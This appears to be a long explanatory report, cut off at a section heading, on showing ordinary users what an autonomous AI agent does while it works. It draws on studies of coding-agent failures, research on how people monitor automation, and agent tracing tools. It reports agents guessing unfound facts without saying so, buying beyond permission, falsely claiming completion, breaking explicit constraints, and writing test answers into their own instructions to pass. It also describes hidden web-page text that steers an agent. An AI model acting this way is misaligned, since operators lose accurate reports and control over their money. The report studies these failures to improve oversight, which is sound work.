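# Showing ordinary users what an autonomous AI agent is doing while it works

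## What an agent's operator needs to see

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking, typing, running commands or sending messages. It can book a hotel as well as recommend one, as a chatbot might. In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defined such systems by their ability to "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision", which is much of their appeal. An agent's operator is the person it acts for, who can stop or redirect it. Many operators have no technical training and cannot read code or a technical log, and they seldom watch a run from beginning to end. If the agent goes wrong halfway through, they depend on what the product shows on the screen.

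Suppose a parent plans to visit an aquarium four times in the coming year with her partner and two children, aged five and two. She asks an agent to work out whether annual passes would cost less than day tickets, and to buy whichever is cheaper. The agent finds the adult ticket price and the pass prices on the aquarium's website, but no price for a five-year-old. It guesses a plausible price, uses it in the comparison, buys the passes and reports that they were cheaper. This example adapts a task given to people trying out a browser agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that study did estimate the youth price in several runs, but the purchase is invented.

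A single guess can change which tickets an agent buys. Suppose an adult day ticket costs $35, the toddler gets in free, and passes for the whole family cost $370. If the older child's ticket costs *c* dollars, day tickets for four visits cost 4 × (2 × 35 + *c*) = 280 + 4*c* dollars, which is less than the passes only if *c* is below 22.50. An agent that estimates the child's ticket at $25 gets $380 for the day tickets and buys the passes. If the real price is $20, day tickets would have cost $360, and the parent has overpaid by $10.

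Ten dollars is a small amount, but this is a silent error, a mistake that produces no visible sign of failure. The agent's arithmetic was right, no error message appeared, and the final answer looks exactly like the answer from a run in which the agent had found the price. The agent has also gone off task, meaning its actions no longer serve what the operator asked for, or go beyond what she allowed.

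### From an action to an intervention

Six things have to happen, in order, before the parent can put this right. The software records what the agent did, something picks the relevant item out of that record, and the item reaches her screen. She then notices it, understands why it matters, and acts while she can still cancel the purchase or get her money back. Each step depends on the one before it, so if one fails, all the later ones fail too.

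The chance of catching the error is the product of the six steps' probabilities of success, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each step works nine times in ten, that chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. It can never be higher than the probability of the least likely step. If the parent opens the record of a run one time in ten, she will miss at least nine errors in ten, even if the record is flawless, unless something else draws her attention to them.

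The software running the agent, not the agent itself, writes the action log, which is a reliable record of clicks and page loads. But the log can miss the agent's estimates. In the aquarium run, it would show the visits to the ticket pages and then the payment, but it would include the guess only if the agent happened to write it down in its reasoning.

Choosing what to show an operator is hard because most of a run is clutter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of web agents by hand and marked the steps a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The runs averaged 12.26 steps, of which they marked an average of 3.09. The rest were homepages loading, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed clicks. The steps, stated reasons, screenshots and short summaries selected for the operator make up the trace. Many operators read only the self-report, the agent's message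 describing what it did.

Products show an agent's activity in several ways, which differ mostly in the attention they require from the operator. A live view shows the agent's screen or browser as it acts, but helps only while the operator is watching. An activity indicator, such as a light, a coloured border or a progress bar, can be read at a glance but gives little detail. An alert is meant to bring the operator's attention back at a particular moment, and a confirmation prompt pauses the agent until the operator approves or refuses an action.

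Even if the parent sees a line reading "child ticket, $25", she may have no reason to doubt it, because the problem is that the figure has no source. She may also see it too late. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warned that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. OpenAI sensibly concluded from the same difficulty that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

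### Ways of going off task

How much an operator could see, even with a perfect memory and all afternoon to look, depends on the way the agent went wrong.

An agent can take the right kind of action on the wrong target, such as buying tickets for the wrong Saturday or for an aquarium in another city. The wrong date or name appears on the page and probably in the confirmation email, so the parent can spot the mistake without technical knowledge, as long as she remembers what she asked for.

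The agent guessed the child's price without saying so, and it may have made other unstated assumptions in the same run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and that the agent assumed the family was from outside Washington state, whose residents could pay less. Such assumptions are the hardest to notice because the only evidence is that the agent never found a page or never asked a question.

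An agent can exceed its permission by buying when the operator asked it only to compare, or by buying more than she wanted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the examples of extra items in a shopping cart and enrolment in services nobody requested. These actions usually leave a visible sign, such as a line in the basket or a charge on the card, but it tends to be where the operator has no reason to look, because she is checking the thing she asked for. The paper, which is about software that grades agents, recommends a separate check of the whole run because a list of requirements written beforehand cannot name every extra thing an agent might do.

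An agent may also pick up instructions from a web page. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that what an agent reads off a screen can mix the user's intent with harmless page content and text planted by an attacker. A ticket reseller's page might contain text, hidden from human visitors, that tells any agent to choose the premium pass. The parent would see a premium pass in the basket but have little chance of seeing why, and she might naturally but wrongly assume the agent thought it was better value. Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where it began, and in attacks like this the two are often far apart.

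Last, the agent may falsely report that it has finished. For example, it might say it bought the aquarium passes when the payment failed. The operator can catch this by checking the report against outside evidence. In this case, there would be no confirmation email or charge. An operator who reads only the agent's report won't learn of the failure until they arrive at the aquarium.

### What developers catch

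The largest count of such failures in real use comes from programming, where agents were adopted early and left transcripts. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass to remove claims the transcript did not support, which left 16,118 episodes. Human experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent genuine. An episode could fall into more than one category, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent. The right-hand column illustrates each category with an invented mishap at the aquarium.

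| Category | Share of episodes | Aquarium counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Buys at once, though told to ask first |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | Compares prices for one visit instead of four |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | Reports a purchase that failed |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Adds up the prices wrongly |
| Wrong diagnosis of the situation | 11.56% | Takes a pop-up for a closed ticket office |
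| Overreach on the agent's own initiative | 10.20% | Adds parking to the order |
| Operational error | 2.87% | Types the date in a format the site rejects |

More than a third of the episodes involved an agent breaking a rule that the developer had spelled out. Misread intent is most similar to the aquarium guess. In 44.10 percent of those episodes, the developer left a gap in the request and the agent filled it with something plausible.

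Most of these episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.50 percent of them the developer lost effort and trust, and only 11 episodes in the whole collection did damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues are right not to take comfort from that. Transcripts showed a resolution in only 9.33 percent of episodes. Of those, 91.49 percent took explicit pushback from the developer, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99 percent. Agents did better with operational errors, fixing about a fifth of the resolved cases on their own, because a failed command returns an error message immediately. Where the environment gave no such signal, the correction nearly always came from a person who understood what they were seeing.

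The study also compared two ways of working. Some developers sit beside the agent in a code editor. Others hand over larger pieces of work from a command line, which is nearer to what the parent does. Constraint violations made up 49.49 percent of command-line episodes, against 32.26 percent in editors, and when something did break, the damage more often reached beyond the code itself. Episodes were rarer per turn on the command line, though nobody can tell from these data whether the agents erred less there or the developers caught less. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate fell, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports took a growing share of what remained. (For self-reports, the rise is not statistically significant within either setting taken alone.)

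All these figures include only failures that somebody noticed and complained about. Tang and colleagues designed the study that way because a transcript is poor evidence of what a developer silently put up with. The aquarium error would not appear in such a collection, because the parent had no complaint.

### Why developers' tools do not serve this reader

Many tools already display an agent's run. Zhang and colleagues reviewed step-by-step viewers, overview panels and flowcharts, and found that they were mostly designed for developers who need to debug AI tools. The raw records are hard to read. For example, one recorded observation that they reproduce consists of numbered fragments of HTML, the code behind a web page.

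The developer and the parent want different things, so translating the jargon would not be enough. A developer opens a trace to find out which component failed, so that the next run goes better. The parent cannot repair the agent and doesn't want to; she wants to know whether to keep the passes. She also knows things that no developer does, such as where the family lives and that they would only ever go on weekends. A display that showed her the agent's assumptions would let her use that knowledge, which a list of clicks does not. Unlike a developer, she has no tests to flag errors and no earlier version to restore. Chan and colleagues had this sort of user in mind when they wrote that a malfunction may not be apparent to someone without the relevant expertise.

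Zhang and colleagues note that people delegate tedious work to be rid of it. A tool that users must read closely takes up some of the time the agent saved them.

### Who has asked for legible agents

People have wanted to be able to follow what agents do for as long as the current generation of agents has existed. OpenAI's 2023 paper, in a section on the "legibility of agent activity", proposed that companies give users a ledger of the agent's actions, as a lighter measure than asking them to approve each one. It also warned that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and may grow too long for anyone to keep up with. One question it left open was how users could easily pick out the actions most likely to be mistaken, which is again the selection problem.

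Chan and colleagues called for a broader kind of visibility, which includes information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assessed identifiers that mark an agent as an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Much of their focus was on regulators and the companies that run agents. A company could keep excellent logs of this kind without showing them to the parent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they run, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Those people must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, override its output and stop it safely. These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026,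 they will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that buys aquarium tickets is unlikely to fall into either category.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, proposed regulating the screen itself, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. From 22 existing systems they drew six design patterns that a regulator could mandate:

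- visible thoughts, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision on sensitive sites
- rules that the user can set, for instance on when the agent must ask
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display of whether the agent is working in a sealed-off environment, and whether the seal is holding

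They advise regulators to start where companies have the least reason to act on their own. Many companies already show an agent's thoughts, but few report whether the seal is intact. They also acknowledge that visible reasoning helps only if it is faithful and comes in the right amount, and that users may stop paying attention if the product requires them to watch.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the most recent call for legibility, makes it one of ten principles for managing agents and cites a commitment by a coalition of major Chinese developers. The companies promise to show users the full chain of execution and also to actively flag critical operations, on the reasoning that no user can monitor every step. A payment would surely count as critical, but a guessed price might not, since the agent executes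 nothing when it guesses.

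## Why people stop noticing problems in automation they watch

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied how often people missed things while watching machines work in radar rooms, power stations and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on the problem, that engineers who automate a plant because they distrust its operators still leave those operators the jobs that nobody knows how to automate. One of those jobs is watching for rare failures of the automation, which people are bad at.

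Bainbridge gave two main reasons why people miss problems in automation they monitor. First, however hard they try, people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Second, she called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster or better than the operator. He can't check its decisions as it makes them, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the job in the first place, it's unclear what he would judge them by.

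The second reason applies only partly to the parent buying aquarium passes, because she could have looked for the child's price herself in a few minutes. It applies fully when an agent does work that its operator couldn't do, such as comparing insurance policies clause by clause.

Bainbridge also saw that automation can hide faults. A controller that compensates for a leak will hold the readings steady until the leak is too big to offset, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that can't find a price and fills in a plausible one hides its failure. She doubted the usual remedy, making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

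Experiments distinguish four problems with how people monitor automation. Their attention fades during a long watch, they check a machine less when it has usually worked in the past, they lose track of a task they aren't doing themselves, and they look at things without taking them in. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

### Attention fades on a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as the watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a volume from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

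Mackworth built a simplified radar watch that he called the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one each second. It made a double jump about a dozen times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the serviceman watching had to press a key each time. The test lasted two hours. The men missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

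Most of the decline came early, and even at the end the men were catching more than two-thirds of the signals. But they knew exactly what a signal looked like, and one came every few minutes. Someone watching an agent's live view doesn't know what the mistake will look like, or whether there will be one.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, note that performance can drop after as little as 15 minutes of monitoring. Staying vigilant is tiring and stressful, and people take breaks from it by thinking about something else while their eyes stay on the screen. Pilots do this too, but they can keep their attention on the task when they expect a short period that matters. This suggests that an operator could watch an agent closely for two minutes more easily than she could watch it moderately well for forty, if she knew which two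 minutes mattered.

Fading attention is probably the parent's smallest problem, because it affects people who keep watching, and she is unlikely to watch a forty-minute run at all.

### People check less when a machine has usually worked

Complacency means checking automation less when it has usually worked. For years, the evidence for it came mostly from looking back at accidents. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

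Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

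After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were doing much worse than those whose automation varied in reliability. Overall, they caught roughly a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the variable-reliability group caught roughly four-fifths. But when people had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they detected them very well, and it no longer mattered whether the reliability varied.

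That last result distinguishes complacency from the fading attention in the Clock Test, where the men got worse at their job even though it was the only one they had. Complacency appeared when people had other work and neglected the automation, and an agent's operator nearly always has other work.

One weakness of the experiment is that the automation failed several times in a session, whereas good automation in real life may fail once in months. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 by including only one automation failure in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three tasks, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the engine did equally well early and late.

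Bainbridge thought it a mistake to fake computer failures in control rooms, where people often suggested adding artificial signals to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The same objection seems to apply to making an AI agent a little erratic to keep its operator alert.

### People lose track of work they aren't doing

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. When automation takes over a task, all three can suffer, which makes it hard for the person to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide it into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty working out what state it is in.

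Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which people chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make recommendations. The program's level of control varied across five conditions, from giving no help to making every decision. Then the program failed and people had to choose for themselves. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions. The loss of awareness was worst under full automation and milder where people had kept some part in the decision. People under full automation could still report the basic facts in front of them but understood them less well.

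Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people understand something better when they work it out than when they watch it happen. This is an inference from the pattern of results, but it fits the aquarium case well. If the parent had compared the prices herself, she would have looked for a child's ticket price, failed to find one, and known it was missing. Watching the agent visit the same pages, she would not have noticed the gap.

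Bainbridge described how some control-room operators came in a quarter to half an hour before they took over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they could use later, more than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly has none of this and must act on very little information. A user who returns to an agent after twenty minutes of other work is in the same position, except that the agent can usually wait for her.

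Drivers in simulators also respond to critical events much later when the car is driving itself than when they are driving, often only after an alarm sounds. They may have lost track of what was happening, or they may have chosen to rely on the alarm, and the delay alone isn't enough to determine which.

### People look without taking things in

An operator who looks at a warning may still not notice it. The best evidence for this comes from a 2007 study of airline pilots by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens.

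An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and short labels on the main flight display show the pilots which are active. Pilots who misread the mode can be badly surprised by what the aircraft does next. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment with ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. They made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. At three points, the experimenters made the display show a mode label that didn't belong in that part of the flight.

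*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US aviation regulator, reports that the pilots spent an average of 2.5 percent of their time looking at the mode labels. Each time a wrong label appeared, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. Only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, and only on one occasion.

In the pilots' defence, the false labels did not change how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who trusted the altitude and speed over a label was not making a dangerous mistake.

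Later in the same flight, after a change of cruising altitude, the autopilot entered a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label for the wrong mode but did nothing. Many of the pilots who failed to descend on time were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had not descended.

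That could be because some pilots didn't take in the label at all. Their glances at the mode labels averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Others may have read the label correctly without knowing what it implied. Mumaw had already complained that airlines mostly taught pilots how to use the automation and neglected why and when to use it. Similarly, the parent might skim past a line reading "youth price estimated", or read it without realising that the whole comparison depended on it.

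A strong expectation makes the first kind of failure more likely. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which close to half of the people following one part of the action in a video fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. They connect it to an accident in which a crew checked the flaps before take-off but did not see that the setting was wrong.

Sarter's review suggests that neglect of mode labels is widespread. In an earlier simulator study, the pilot flying the aircraft looked at them 4.7 percent of the time. In another study, pilots never looked at the labels to confirm about 40 percent of 418 mode changes. This rate did not differ significantly between changes caused by the pilot and those caused by the automation, so pilots did not reliably check that their own commands had gone through.

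Pilots do watch the aircraft's altitude, its speed and whether its wings are level, and they remember these well when somebody interrupts the simulation and asks. An agent's user will probably do the equivalent, glancing at the basket and the total and ignoring the list of steps. This is sensible, and the user would notice tickets for the wrong Saturday. But they would miss the guessed price, because the basket looks the same whether or not the agent guessed.

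### Why people look less at a reliable agent

Wickens and his colleagues turned findings like these into a formula that predicts where people look. Its name, SEEV, comes from its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots, and give it as:

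P = *s*S − *ef*EF + *ex*EX + *v*V

P is the probability that a person will look at a particular area. The capital letters are properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person.

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event there catches the eye. A change with no increase in brightness scores 1 and repeated flashing scores 4. With no event, salience is zero.
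- Effort (EF) is the work of looking there. The software takes the angle between the new area and the current one and divides it by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something to change there: none, low, moderate or high, which score 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.
- Value (V) is the importance of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

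Suppose the parent is writing a letter on her laptop while the agent works in a panel at the side of the screen. The letter matters more to her, so writing has a value of 0.8 and supervising the agent 0.2. The panel is 30 degrees from where she is looking, which makes the effort 0.333. In her first week with the agent, it often gets stuck or asks her things, and her expectancy is moderate. After three months of trouble-free runs, her expectancy is low. In the last row of the table, the panel is in a hidden browser tab and effort is set to the maximum, although the effort scale is intended for angles. The numbers are invented, and every weight is 1.

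| Where she might look | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her letter | 0.666 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.466 |
| Agent's panel, first week | 0.666 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Agent's panel, after three months | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Agent's panel in a hidden tab, after three months | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.467 |

If she divides her glances in proportion to the scores, she looks at the panel in about 27 percent of them in the first week and 12 percent after three months. In the hidden tab, the score is below zero, so the formula predicts that she won't look at all. Different weights would change the percentages, but any positive weight on expectancy makes the third row's score lower than the second's.

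A mistaken purchase costs as much in the third month as in the first, so the value term hasn't changed. The whole drop in attention comes from the agent's good record. When the agent does guess a price, the line with the guess has no added salience, because it appears in the same type as every other line.

A panel of steps that always scrolls in the same way is much like an altimeter during a controlled descent. The altimeter moves constantly, but at a rate the pilot already knows, and Gore and colleagues treat a constant rate of change as no change at all. Constant scrolling therefore does not necessarily mean the panel should score high on expectancy.

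People's expectation of a problem can also rise quickly. In an experiment that Sarter describes, researchers paused a simulated flight and told the Airbus pilots that something would go wrong after it resumed. The pilots had been looking mostly at the navigation and flight displays, but after the warning they looked mainly at the display that shows the state of the aircraft's systems.

The formula has worked well in cockpits. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked in an automated 747. It has also had some success in predicting what people will miss. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as a blocked runway or a warning light. It found a correlation of 0.73 between the miss rates in those studies and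 the rates predicted by a version of the formula extended to cover noticing.

Across the pooled studies, pilots missed 48 percent of events when nothing had gone wrong before, and 29 percent when something already had. But that difference came from events visible through the window, where the rates were 50 and 23 percent. For events on cockpit instruments, pilots missed 41 percent either way. Some of these comparisons rest on few studies. Still, an agent's panel is more like a cockpit instrument than the view through the window, so it isn't safe to assume that seeing one problem will make an operator notice the next.

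### When checking less makes sense

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers were too quick to call people complacent, because someone who checks a reliable gauge as often as its failure rate justifies will still miss some failures. To show that someone was complacent, researchers must first establish how often that person should have checked.

For an agent's operator, checking a run is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *k*. Here *p* is the chance that the run contains a serious error, *L* is the loss if it does, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error in time, and *k* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*.

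Suppose the parent has the agent book a holiday, and a guess like the one about the child's ticket could lead it to choose a package that costs $400 more than the best one. A check takes six minutes, which she values at $2, and finds half of all such errors. If the agent makes this error in one of every 20 bookings, a check saves her $10 on average, so she should do it. If the error occurs in one of every 200, a check saves $1 and she should skip it. For the $10 overpayment at the aquarium, a check would save only 25 cents on average even at one error in 20, so she should skip that too.

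Skilled people seem to look roughly this way. Wickens, Goh and colleagues recorded where 12 pilots looked during simulated flights, and a model based on expected value accounted for 94 percent of the variation.

Moray's argument is sound, but the calculation depends on *p*, which the parent can only estimate from the errors she has noticed. If the agent makes a serious error in one booking in 20, and she notices one in ten of those errors, she sees an error in only one booking in 200. On that evidence she stops checking, though each check would have saved her $10. She then notices even fewer errors, so the agent seems even more reliable.

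The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that people divide their attention according to the likely losses. Its constant-reliability condition included both consistently good and consistently poor automation. If people divided their attention this way, they would have watched the poor automation closely, and detection in that condition shouldn't have been so bad.

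An agent's good record also applies only to the kinds of tasks it has done. Fifty faultless grocery orders are little evidence that it can handle a visa application, but the operator sees the same panel for both and may well expect just as few errors. The record may also stop applying if the company replaces the underlying model, which it can do without changing anything the operator would notice.

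### How far the comparison with pilots holds

Airline pilots have years of training and are paid partly to watch the aircraft, and one of the two has the specific role of monitoring. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time looking at the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level fell from 212.8 seconds to 47.8. The monitoring pilot didn't make up for this, as his time on it also fell, from 58.5 seconds to 39.8. Both looked more at the navigation display instead. An untrained person watching an agent alone while busy with another task is unlikely to do better.

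The cockpit miss rates don't predict how often users will miss problems with agents. The people in nearly all these experiments had been told to watch, so failing to look was a lapse. The parent handed over the task so that she could do something else instead of watching. Complacency and low expectancy therefore describe her situation better than the Clock Test does. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on agents in office work, compares the person who monitors an agent to Bainbridge's plant operator. That comparison fits an employee whose job is to supervise agents all day much better than it fits the parent.

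Drivers of partly automated cars are more like the ordinary user of an AI agent. They have no special training in supervising automation, and many bought it for convenience. But unlike that user, they must still scan the road, and they can't pause the car while they work out what is happening.

An agent can usually stop safely. Bainbridge thought that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machine should just stop, and she kept her harder advice for things like aircraft, which can't. An agent that pauses before paying for the passes harms nobody. The parent can take ten minutes to reconstruct what it did, or check everything at the end of the run while there is still time for a refund. Neither requires her to stay vigilant. If she has lost track of what the agent was doing, she mainly loses time rather than safety, unless it has already done something she can't undo.

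The variability of human performance can also help an operator notice problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's tradition, argues that the field treats this variability as a liability to control, even though few of the field's own solutions would work without it. The parent might catch the guessed price because she took her nephew to the same aquarium last summer and happens to remember that his ticket cost $20.

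## Step-by-step records of an agent's actions

To help the parent work out what her agent did before it bought the passes, most agent products would give her a list of its steps. The list is meant to let users spot mistakes by showing them everything the agent did. In the studies so far, people with such a list have missed about four or five errors in ten. Newer displays have made checking faster and people more confident, but haven't clearly helped them catch more errors.

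### How a run becomes a trace

An agent that uses a browser works in a loop. It receives a description of the current page, writes some reasoning about what to do next, and issues an action such as a click. The browser carries out the action, and the loop starts again with the new page. Zhang and colleagues, who built HANSEL to help users check finished runs, write step number *i* as

s*ᵢ* = (o*ᵢ*, r*ᵢ*, a*ᵢ*, u*ᵢ*)

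where *o* is the observation, *r* the reasoning, *a* the action and *u* the web address where the action took place. The result of an action has no slot of its own because it turns up in the next step's observation. A run is the list of these steps in order. Here is how one step of the aquarium run might look, with invented contents:

| Part of the step | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Several hundred numbered page elements, including "Adult $35" | The software |
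| Reasoning | "No youth price listed. I will assume about $25." | The agent |
| Action | click(index=24) | The agent issues it, the software records it |
| Web address | The aquarium's ticket page | The software |

The guess appears only in the reasoning row, which is the least reliable because agents do not always describe their own work accurately.

Software condenses the steps into a trace so that the parent doesn't have to read several hundred numbered page elements. Magentic-UI, the research interface for a browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their studies, is a fairly typical example. Before the agent starts, it shows a plan that the user can edit. It then lists the agent's actions under each item of the plan, with a written description of each action. If the user collapses an item, a short summary replaces the list. A second panel shows a live view of the browser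 and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the run ends, the final answer appears at the bottom.

The guess can disappear from the record at any of these points. The action list might collapse into an item called "Find ticket prices", with a summary reporting that the agent found them. The screenshot would show a ticket page without a price for a five-year-old, which looks like any other. Some screenshots don't show what the agent read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to retake some by hand for their later studies because Magentic-UI had captured the page before it loaded, or had cited text further down the page without scrolling to it.

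### What developers' tools record

Developers' tools record much more. Their basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with start and end times. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for the company's dashboard, describes spans for each agent, each model response, and each use of a tool such as web search. A developer can open any span to see its inputs, outputs, duration and status.

In one real example from the documentation, an agent handed parts of a job to two helper agents. The job took 97 seconds and produced 24 spans: three for agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. Together the three agents processed 252,468 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which is more than anyone could read in that time.

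Each span has a status that shows the developer whether the operation completed, failed or was left unfinished. A page load would count as completed even if the ticket page it returned had no youth price. OpenAI builds the trace only after the agent's turn has ended, and live progress comes through a separate channel, so no one can use the trace to step in during the turn.

Many companies want their monitoring tools to be able to read one another's records, and OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for such data, has drafted conventions for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers each call to an agent, including the agent's name, the model it uses and the number of tokens used. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets the format for tool calls. Software that follows this format must record the type of operation and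 the type of any error, and should record the tool's name. Recording the tool's input and output, the user's request and the model's replies is optional, and the developer has to switch it on.

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for this, since such content is bulky and often private. A log of the aquarium run could easily contain the children's names. But under the default settings, the record would show that a browsing tool ran several times without an error, but not what the agent looked for or found. That's enough to diagnose an outage, but it wouldn't help anyone find a guessed price. The format is also still changing. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

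Some tools do more to help a person read the record. LangChain's *Observability concepts* describes how LangSmith, the company's tracing product, stores an agent's work in traces of up to 25,000 operations each. To make a trace manageable, LangChain offers three views: one that reads like a conversation, one that shows only the input and output of each turn, and one that shows the full details of a single operation. The developer scans the conversation for something odd, then clicks through to the details.

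The conversation view groups several tool calls made together into one row and hides the model's reasoning until someone clicks on it. This suits a developer looking for a bad tool result, an unexpected handover to another agent or a sudden delay, which are the examples LangChain lists. In the aquarium run, a user would have to click to see the only mention of the guess.

### Separate layers for separate questions

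A single scrolling transcript mixes reasoning, commands, file changes and error messages. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) separates them into four displays of the same run. An activity feed shows reasoning, output and tool calls, each styled differently. An overview shows how long the agent spent on each part of the job. A debugging log lists every call to the model with its token count, and a console shows only the commands and their output. The system is for researchers and developers who run several agents at once, and it draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office.

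Eight people tested AgentGUI. Each answered 14 or 15 factual questions about one finished run in AgentGUI and about another in an existing dashboard with the same information. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93 percent right compared with 80 percent. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about the files an agent had produced, at 74 seconds each.

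Layers evidently help people who know what they are looking for. These participants did, because the quiz asked specific questions and told them where the relevant information was. An operator whose agent has gone off task has no such question in mind. In one of the runs, an agent that was supposed to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions wrote the practice answers into the instructions, against its orders. It scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the real test. This run would have been a good test of whether people notice such a problem without a prompt, but the study didn't measure that. Zhao and colleagues also describe their group of participants as small and rather homogeneous.

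### Most steps have no bearing on the answer

Zhang and colleagues provide the best measure of how much clutter a trace contains. They found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 agent runs were relevant to the answer. Two researchers independently labelled all 1,177 steps and agreed well. They counted facts, search terms, filters and sort orders as evidence. The agents visited 497 pages, of which 211 were relevant.

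The labelling took about 20 hours, or roughly twelve minutes per run. That time went only to separating the useful steps from the rest, which the parent would have to do before she could judge whether those steps were right.

These runs were also short, averaging about 12 steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues designed AgentGUI for agents that work for hours or days. If the same share of steps mattered in a 1,000-step run, a perfect filter would still leave her 250 steps to read. Removing clutter is therefore only a partial solution, and for long tasks the display has to be organised around something other than the sequence of steps.

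### What people missed in Magentic-UI's trace

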